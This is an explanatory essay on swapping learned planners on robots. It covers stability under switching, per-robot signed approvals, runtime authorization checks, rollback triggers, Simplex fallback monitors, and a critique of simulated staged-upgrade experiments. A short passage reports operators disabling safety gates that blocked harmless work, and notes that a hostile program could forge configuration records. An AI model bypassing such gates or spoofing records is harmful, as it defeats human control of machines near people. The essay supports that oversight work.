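With either controller alone, the error spirals in to zero, but the spiral is stretched in the $y$ direction under $A_1$ and in the $x$ direction under $A_2$. If the error starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ under $A_1$, then a quarter turn later, after about 0.05 seconds, $x$ is zero and $y$ has a magnitude of about 3. If the supervisor then switches to $A_2$, $x$ reaches a magnitude of about 9 after another quarter turn. Switching at every quarter turn roughly triples the error each time.

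The usual remedy is to wait between switches. After one of these controllers has run for $\tau$ seconds, the error is at most $\sqrt{10}\,e^{-\tau}$ times what it was at the start. This factor is below 1 when $\tau$ exceeds about 1.15 seconds, so waiting longer than that guarantees that the error shrinks from each switch to the next.

*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse) proved that switching among stable linear systems is safe if it is slow enough on average, so an occasional quick pair of switches does no lasting harm. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a waiting time is long enough as a minimum between switches but not as an average. An operator should therefore enforce a minimum wait after each switch.

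Bumpless transfer prevents a jolt at the handover, but it can't guarantee that repeated switching is stable. In *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems*, Ponce, Carmona and colleagues study systems whose two parts agree exactly at the moment of switching, and find that stable parts can still combine into an unstable system.

A planned upgrade switches once, so a stable candidate will settle afterwards. The risk comes from software that restores the incumbent whenever trouble appears and returns to the candidate once it clears. Requiring a person's approval for every swap also puts minutes between switches. Nobody has equations like these for a learned planner in a crowded corridor, so an engineer can't calculate a safe waiting time for it. Stopping the robot between swaps is more dependable than relying on a delay.

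### What an approval covers

A person approves a planner based on evidence about a particular robot. The stopping tests used that robot's brakes and load, and the shadow run used its camera in its building. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties a deployment claim to a combination of system version, task, robot body, environment, authority and evidence. If the operator changes the model, most of the evidence no longer applies, and the approval lapses.

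Qin and colleagues apply the same idea to activating a new version. A single candidate may run freely in simulation, run only under certain conditions on a real robot, and be unacceptable in a space shared with people.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides about software agents, says an approval should bind one exact effect to one exact state, "never a goal". A building manager who agrees that the robot should deliver parcels faster has therefore not approved any particular planner for doing so. Approving "the delivery software" once and leaving the details to the engineers would be simpler to manage, but that approval would be too broad by this standard. The slides also call for checking the conditions again at the moment of execution and keeping a receipt for every effect.

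The delivery robot can enforce a narrow approval with one more hash:

$$k = H(h_{\text{model}} \,\|\, s_{\text{robot}} \,\|\, h_{\text{config}})$$

Here $h_{\text{model}}$ is the digest of the candidate's manifest, $s_{\text{robot}}$ is the robot's serial number, $h_{\text{config}}$ is the digest of its settings and calibration, and the bars mean concatenation. The approver signs $k$ and an expiry date. If anyone changes the model, moves it to another robot or raises the speed limit, the controller computes a different $k$ and the signature no longer matches.

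The approval would then lapse at step 5 even without step 4. Explicit withdrawal is still worthwhile because a controller might check signatures only at startup, and because it leaves a record. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient took over.

### Rechecking before every command

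RLSOK, an open-source project, distinguishes installed software from approved software because a release can stay installed and running after somebody has revoked its approval or changed the robot's configuration. Immediately before each command, RLSOK is meant to compare the release, robot, configuration and approval with the approved record, and to block the command if any of them differs. Its maintainer describes the project in *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a thread on a robotics forum.

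Another forum member replied that they had "no idea what this actually does" after looking at the website and software. The maintainer later reported a test with simulated hardware. In the test, an operator approved a set-up in which one controller ran five joints, and RLSOK reported that it would allow a command. When a different controller took over the same joints and the approval stayed unchanged, RLSOK reported that it would block the command because the active controller didn't match the approved one.

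That is the right behaviour for a model swap, but the evidence is limited and comes from the project itself. The test sent no motion commands, and the maintainer says the recent evaluation versions send none to robots. The configuration record also isn't authenticated, so a faulty or hostile program might supply a false one.

Checking before every command leaves a short gap. If a revocation reaches the delivery robot just after a check, it takes effect in the next cycle, up to 15 cm later. It is worse if the revocation never arrives, and for that case RLSOK uses short-lived execution permits, which expire unless the robot gets new ones. If a permit lasts five seconds, the delivery robot could travel 7.5 m after losing its wireless connection before halting. A shorter permit would stop a revoked model sooner, but it would also halt the robot in every wireless dead spot.

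### What withdrawing approval costs

The most visible drawback is the interruption. A robot that makes 50 deliveries in an eight-hour day loses about one delivery during a ten-minute wait for approval, so twenty robots lose about twenty deliveries per release. That is a small loss for a monthly upgrade, and the operator can avoid most of it by swapping models while the robots charge.

Robots that can't safely stop, such as a drone in flight, need a different safe state for step 6. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists controlled retreat, safe unloading and transfer to a human among the alternatives to stopping. These usually need a working controller, so somebody has to approve a separate hold controller in advance, and the swap must not replace it. In the LITHE trial, the low-level controller held the arm up for 1.5 seconds while the high-level program was frozen. But LITHE replaces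 that same low-level controller, and there is no controller below it to hold the arm during the swap.

For such robots, a person could approve the candidate beforehand. The approval would take effect at the swap, when the controller changes the pointer and the approval record together. This removes the pause, but also the person's chance to look at the robot before it moves under new control. Approving a model this way seems justified only if stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

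A person who approves twenty robots every week may soon approve them without reading anything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes effective human control from nominal control, in which the operator has a button but lacks the information, training or time to use it well. An approval form that shows only a version number and a green tick gives the approver only nominal control.

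Automatic gates have a similar weakness. In *Exploring Runtime Trust and Authorization Patterns for ROS2-Based Autonomous Systems*, a forum thread that Tushar started, one developer warned that operators switch off a gate once it has blocked harmless work in front of an audience. That developer's gate fired in 5 of 100 harmless episodes, all from two of the ten tasks, so the team concluded that the gate's boundary was in the wrong place. Another contributor wrote that declaring permitted actions has to be "nearly free", or teams will bypass it.

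The delivery robot's operator can keep human decisions rare and let software do the repetitive checking. One person could read the evidence once and sign for twenty robots with identical settings, listed by serial number, while each robot compares its own $k$ in every cycle. The approval form could ask for a one-sentence description of the worst failure in the shadow run. The operator could also occasionally submit a release with a known serious fault, after making sure it can never run, to test whether the approver notices.

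Rollback is the hardest case because the previous model was already approved for the same robot, and requiring a new approval delays the return to a familiar model. In Tushar's thread, an RLSOK developer gives an offline example of a gate that allows a configuration, blocks it after a change, allows it again once it is restored, and blocks it after someone revokes the release. With this gate, restoring a configuration makes its approval valid again unless someone has revoked it.

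That rule is convenient but too lenient for the delivery robot. The operator may have replaced the old model because it missed glass doors, and the building may have more of them now. The robot can stand still during the checks, so a rollback should go through all seven steps, including fresh approval. For a drone in flight, the approver could name the old model as a standby in advance, with an expiry date and the same configuration. A revoked model should never be eligible.

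### Rules for approving software changes

Regulators face a similar problem, because a full review of every small change would stop manufacturers from correcting faults. In the United States, a 2022 law lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the maker can release a retrained model without a new submission, as long as the model stays within the plan. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

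UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for road vehicles. An authority certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates. The manufacturer must check whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's original approval and, if so, go back to the authority. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation. After a failed update, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

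The EU's Machinery Regulation is more relevant to the delivery robot. As of October 2026, it does not yet apply but is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a digital change can be a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A new planner probably doesn't meet that threshold if the safety scanner and speed limit stay the same, but it may well do so if it needs a smaller protected zone.

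All three sets of rules make a planned change easier than an unplanned one, and they focus on the manufacturer's evidence and process. They don't generally require a person to approve each machine after each update, so the seven steps are stricter in that respect. An operator could make these approvals more manageable by writing a similar plan. The plan might allow retraining on new images from the same building, with the same inputs, speed limit and stop tests. A release within the plan would still need a signature for each robot, but the approver would only have to read the differences. A new camera, a higher speed or a move to a hospital would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

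## Rollback, and an experiment on the whole sequence

A model can pass every gate and still drive badly once it controls the robot. A planner that never corrects a small steering error looks normal in shadow mode, and the building may change a week after the swap. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues therefore treat each newly activated version as provisional. Software keeps measuring its performance and decides whether to let it continue, restrict it, ask a person, or roll back to the previous version.

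### Triggers for a rollback

Some events should stop the delivery robot the first time they happen, such as a collision, an output that isn't a number, or a protective stop for a person the new model never reported. Other problems, such as failed deliveries or needless stops, show up only as a rate, and the operator has to choose a limit for that rate.

Suppose the old model failed in 2% of its 50 deliveries a day, and the operator orders a rollback after any day with four or more failures. A new model that is just as good will reach that limit by chance on about one day in 56. A new model that fails three times as often will reach it on about 35% of days, so the operator will wait almost three days on average before ordering a rollback. Lowering the limit to three failures cuts the wait to less than two days but causes a false alarm about every 13 days. In a fleet of twenty robots, at least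 one would raise a false alarm on about 30% of days even with a limit of four, so a fleet operator should set a limit on the fleet's combined failures.

When a trigger fires, the software should withdraw the new model's approval and hold the robot in a safe state. A person then approves the old model, as in any other swap. Qin and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for the new version. A hard rollback removes it from use, a soft demotion sends it back to isolated tests or shadow mode, and a profile demotion restricts it to lower-risk environments. For example, a planner that struggles in a crowded lobby might keep working in a locked storeroom.

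### Keeping the old model ready

The old model should stay in memory after the swap, because reloading it for a rollback would mean reading and checking a large file while the robot may be blocking a corridor. It can also run in shadow mode, as the new model did before the swap. That way it keeps track of a person who has stepped behind a pillar, and the operator can compare the two models directly on the same images.

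The old planner may not work, even if it is still loaded, when the rest of the robot has changed. For example, if the new release converts the robot's settings file to a new format, the old planner may fail to start or may read a speed limit from the wrong field. The operator should keep the complete old release, including its settings and calibration, and practise a rollback at the charging dock before relying on it.

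An upgrade can also remove something that the rollback needs. Qin and colleagues describe a grasping skill whose new version grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. Each action stays within the safety rules, but the rollback procedure relied on that alignment. So before activating a new version, they check that the system can reload the old one and that its monitor can still detect known failures.

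Rollback must also restore the monitor's records. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, the software restored an old module's parameters but not its performance history, so the reference score could still come from the version it had just removed. According to the paper, a restored module may also perform worse than it used to, because its surroundings may have changed since it was trained.

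### A verified controller behind the learned one

A rollback returns control to another learned model, which may have dangerous faults of its own. The Simplex architecture falls back to a simpler controller instead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them controls the machine. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and updating control systems while they run, which is similar to admitting a new model to a working robot.

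The safe controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). For the delivery robot, it could be a program that brakes the robot and keeps it still.

Deciding when to switch is harder, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls it the key challenge in a Simplex design. Its framework calculates the positions a vehicle could reach with the learned controller's command, and those another vehicle could reach if it keeps its speed and direction for a short time.

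The delivery robot's monitor has to switch while braking can still prevent a collision. If a person might walk towards the robot at speed $u$, the monitor must act when the distance between them falls to

$$g = v\,(T_c + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(T_c + t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $T_c$ one control cycle, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking rate. At 1.5 m/s, with the reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking rate of 1.5 m/s² from the stop tests, the distance is 1.2 m for a person standing still. For a person approaching at 1.5 m/s, it is 3.15 m. The longer distance gives better protection, but the robot would then brake for almost everyone in a corridor. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the general point that the high-assurance controller may cost performance.

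Proving that the fallback is safe can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a variant in which neither controller has to be proven safe and the fallback may be wrong. The safety guarantee then depends on the module that chooses between the two controllers.

Simplex differs from a rollback in speed and purpose. Its monitor can react to a single dangerous command within one cycle, while a rollback often responds to a pattern over hours or days. The safe controller, here the braking program, protects people but doesn't deliver parcels. Restoring the old model lets deliveries continue, but the operator has only test results and experience as evidence that it is safe, and it may share a blind spot with the new model if both learned from the same recordings. The delivery robot should therefore use both. The braking program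 should take over at once, and a person should decide later whether to restore the old model.

Returning to the learned controller after the danger has passed is a separate problem. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the fallback keeps control forever. Their version can give control back to a neural controller and retrain it after a dangerous command. For the delivery robot, a retrained controller would be a new candidate and would have to go through the gates again.

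Simplex is still being proposed for learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the layer that acts during operation, because testing and verification before release can't guarantee that a system will encounter only behaviour its engineers anticipated.

### An upgrade pipeline on a simulated arm

Qin and colleagues tested a complete upgrade process, from registration to rollback, on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Their process uses four compatibility checks:

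- The interface check asks whether the existing planner can still call the new version.
- The policy check asks whether the existing safety rules cover everything the new version has permission to do.
- The behavioural check compares averages for success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries.
- The recovery check asks whether the system could still stop the new version safely or return to the old one.

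Each check gives a score of up to 1, and the minimum scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 respectively. The checks are the second of seven stages. In the first, a registry stores the candidate without letting it run. The remaining five, in order, are isolated (sandbox) tests with added noise and delays, shadow mode, activation, monitoring, and rollback with a record of what happened.

This overlaps with the delivery robot's gates, but it has no signature check or repeated-run test and deals with stopping only as part of recovery. The results are therefore evidence for staged upgrades in general, not for these six gates.

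For each of the three skills, the team made six sound candidates and eight faulty ones, or 42 in total. Screening accepted all 18 sound candidates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. It caught every candidate with a changed interface, wider permissions or clearly worse behaviour. The six faulty candidates that got through had combined scores of about 0.96 across the four checks, which Qin and colleagues describe as near the threshold for activation. They report that later stages caught all six.

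The main experiment compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds, with 15 random seeds. The table gives averages for the last round:

| Result | No upgrades | Direct replacement | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is one that leads to unsafe movement. The difference between 60% and 0% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), and so is the difference in rule violations (p = 0.016). The 5.5-point loss in task success is less certain (p = 0.094), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6. Qin and colleagues think the process probably does reduce task success slightly, and estimate that 25 to 30 seeds would be enough to settle the question.

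Shadow mode accounted for 40% of the detections before activation. It found eight cases per run in which a candidate kept retrying, none of which had appeared in the sandbox, and 17 cases of drift towards the limits of the safety rules. These tests involved noise and timing that the sandbox hadn't reproduced, though the "live" inputs also came from a simulator.

To test rollback, the team activated upgrades and then disturbed them with sensor noise, delayed motors, unfamiliar object positions, or all three together. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of attempts (48 attempts for each of five seeds). The rate ranged from 78.3% to 81.7% across the four kinds of disturbance.

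### Removing one stage at a time

The team also estimated how the process would perform without each stage. All the figures are averages over five seeds:

| Version of the process | Faulty candidates caught | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 75.0% | 0% | 79.6% | 67.7% |
| Without shadow mode | 66.7% | 6.2% | 74.1% | 67.2% |
| Without the recovery check | 70.8% | 4.0% | 58.3% | 67.5% |
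| Without monitoring | 62.5% | 10.4% | 52.1% | 66.8% |
| Without rollback | 75.0% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 66.2% |
| Without the sandbox | 58.3% | 12.5% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Interface and policy checks only | 50.0% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 65.8% |
| Direct replacement | 0% | 40.0% | Not applicable | 72.9% |

Task success barely changes between the versions with checks, but unsafe activations rise from zero to 16.7%. An operator who measured only task success could therefore remove most of the process without noticing the increase in unsafe activations.

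Qin and colleagues write that removing monitoring did the most damage on every measure, but their own figures show that removing the sandbox let through more faulty candidates and caused more unsafe activations than removing monitoring did.

The six middle rows are also weaker evidence than the first and last, because the team calculated them from logs of the complete process instead of running the reduced versions. The logs don't record how the robot would behave in situations that arise only when a stage is missing. In one passage, the team reports rerunning two of the reduced versions and finding differences of less than two percentage points, but the paper's discussion of limitations lists independent reruns of the same two versions as future work.

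### How far to trust the results

The whole study took place in simulation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator makes recovery easier because it can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding or touching something. Even so, one rollback in five failed. The timing table gives 89 milliseconds for one seed of the upgrade experiment, but a single candidate takes 2 to 5 seconds in PyBullet, the physics simulator, so at least that timed run must have used a simpler environment.

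The faults closely match the checks because the team created candidates with interface faults and then tested whether an interface check found them. Scores were the same for all three skills, so the 24 faulty candidates are eight designs counted three times, and screening caught six of the eight. The recovery check rejected none of the eight. The two designs that passed scored 0.97 on recovery, far above the minimum of 0.80, so it is hard to explain why removing that check had a large effect.

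Screening also depended on the four limits. When the team lowered them all by 10%, it caught only 37.5% of faulty candidates. When they raised them by 10%, it caught every faulty candidate and still accepted every sound one. But raising the interface limit of 0.95 by 10% gives 1.045, which is higher than any score in the published table, so the stricter setting can't have worked exactly as described.

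More seriously, the paper reports its "false accept rate" inconsistently. It defines the rate as the share of faulty candidates that a process wrongly activates. Direct replacement accepts every faulty candidate, yet its rate is 0% in the screening results and 100% in the table of removed stages. A further experiment, with separate rules for simulation, real robots and spaces shared with people, gives rates of 54.4%, 58.9% and 64.4%. It also reports that the process caught every faulty candidate, which would make the rate 0% under the definition. The text suggests that the three figures measure sound candidates that the process rejected. If so, the process rejected more than half of them, which is very different from accepting all 18.

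The two rates of unsafe activation for direct replacement, 60% and 40%, are easier to reconcile. The 60% rate comes from 15 seeds and the 40% rate from five. Their standard deviations, 49.0 and 48.9 points, are almost exactly what would result if every run scored either 0% or 100%. So there were probably nine unsafe runs out of 15 and two out of five, a difference that chance can easily produce. The rate also didn't rise steadily, since it had reached 100% in the fourth round and was lower in the last.

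Despite these objections, the study supports checking an upgrade in several ways. Comparing declared interfaces and permissions catches faults that are visible in the declarations. Average task success is a poor measure of safety, since direct replacement had the highest success and the most unsafe activations. The study also suggests that isolated tests and shadow mode find different faults, although the 60:40 split depends on the faults the team chose.

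Staged upgrades gained 1.9 percentage points over no upgrades, compared with 7.4 for direct replacement. They therefore kept about a quarter of the average gain, which contradicts the claim that they keep most of the benefit. There were no unsafe activations in 15 runs, but the 95% upper limit on the rate per run is still about 18%, and that limit applies only to similar faults in the same simulator.

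### The companion study

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, from an overlapping team, tests fewer parts of the process but examines its failures more closely. Its experiment with deliberately worsened versions used a simulated two-armed robot that inserts a peg into a hole. The team tested the policy of installing every version and restoring the old one after a drop in performance. It also tested a gate that ran the candidate and the current version for 30 episodes each and rejected the candidate if its average reward was more than 10% lower.

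The gate rejected all 12 worsened versions. This was nearly certain in advance, because the team had damaged them enough to reduce the reward by between 16.0% and 36.4%. A more useful result is the gate's rejection of 22.5% of the undamaged candidates on average, with rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four runs. Some of the undamaged candidates it rejected may really have been worse, because ordinary training can also go wrong.

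Without the gate or rollback, a worsened version reduced reward by 14.5% on average, and further training usually repaired the damage within about one round. In a separate test with milder damage, rollback never triggered in 48 trials, because every drop stayed below its 15% limit.

A detector that compares performance with the median of the last three rounds could also miss a series of small losses. If each version performs 7% worse than the one before, the drop from that median is always about 13.5%. After ten versions, performance has halved without triggering a rollback. The delivery robot's monitor should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the results of the first approved model.

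The study reports several places where the software didn't match its design:

- The gate and rollback ran in a separate experiment program, not in the robot's own runtime.
- The released runtime had no interface check, no time limits and no fallback when a module failed.
- Two of the three planned training methods never ran.
- The documentation described four modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, but each had learned the whole task, and a clock switched between them every 62 steps.

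The clock often switched control away from a module that had already inserted the peg. When the peg went in, it was still in place at the end of only 2.3% of episodes, compared with 73.4% for a single module with the same total training. With the final versions of the modules, letting the successful module keep control raised the rate from 11.2% to 57.1%. This is direct evidence for swapping models between tasks rather than during one, because a second competent model may undo what the first has achieved.

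A safety layer in the same study removed at least 98% of rule violations on five of six tasks, but the robot completed no tasks with it on. The team had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the arm's workspace, and near that zone the layer replaced the whole command with zero, which happened on 75% to 100% of steps. Without the layer, the robot had succeeded on only one task, at a rate of 2%. In the released code, the layer also received a position of zero at every step, wherever the arm was.

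A rollback monitor that counts only bumps and protective stops would give a perfect score to a delivery robot that never leaves its dock, so it also needs to count completed deliveries. The operator should confirm that the safety limits allow a normal trip before testing them with dangerous commands.

### Testing a learned controller on Spot

Boston Dynamics describes a release process for one of its products, the four-legged robot Spot. Spot's earlier controller calculated dozens of possible stepping plans in less than a millisecond and chose one by score. The company replaced part of this planning process with a policy trained by trial and error in more than a million simulations. The policy works with the existing model-based controller, which still helps keep Spot upright.

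Boston Dynamics first tested the policy in simulations of increasing difficulty, for example with less and less friction on the floor. It checked that the policy improved Spot's performance in particular situations without worsening it in hundreds of others. The policy then controlled an internal fleet that runs day and night, totaling more than 2,000 hours a week, on stairs and different floors and in simulated weather. Where they could, engineers recreated falls in simulation and used them to train or test the next version. Customers received the policy in a software update after thousands of hours of simulated and real running.

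This process fills the largest gap left by shadow mode, because the new policy has to deal with the results of its own steps. It also keeps early falls away from customers. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, but it sells the robot and gives no fall rate for the new policy.

Measuring such an improvement takes a lot of running time. The earlier controller went hundreds of hours between falls. If the average was 400 hours, the internal fleet would have had about five falls a week. If the new policy halves that rate and the company runs each version for four weeks, it would expect about 20 falls with the old version and 10 with the new one. Two equally good versions would still produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. Twenty delivery robots working eight hours a day run for a total of 800 hours in a five-day week, so their operator would need ten weeks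 per version to collect the same evidence.
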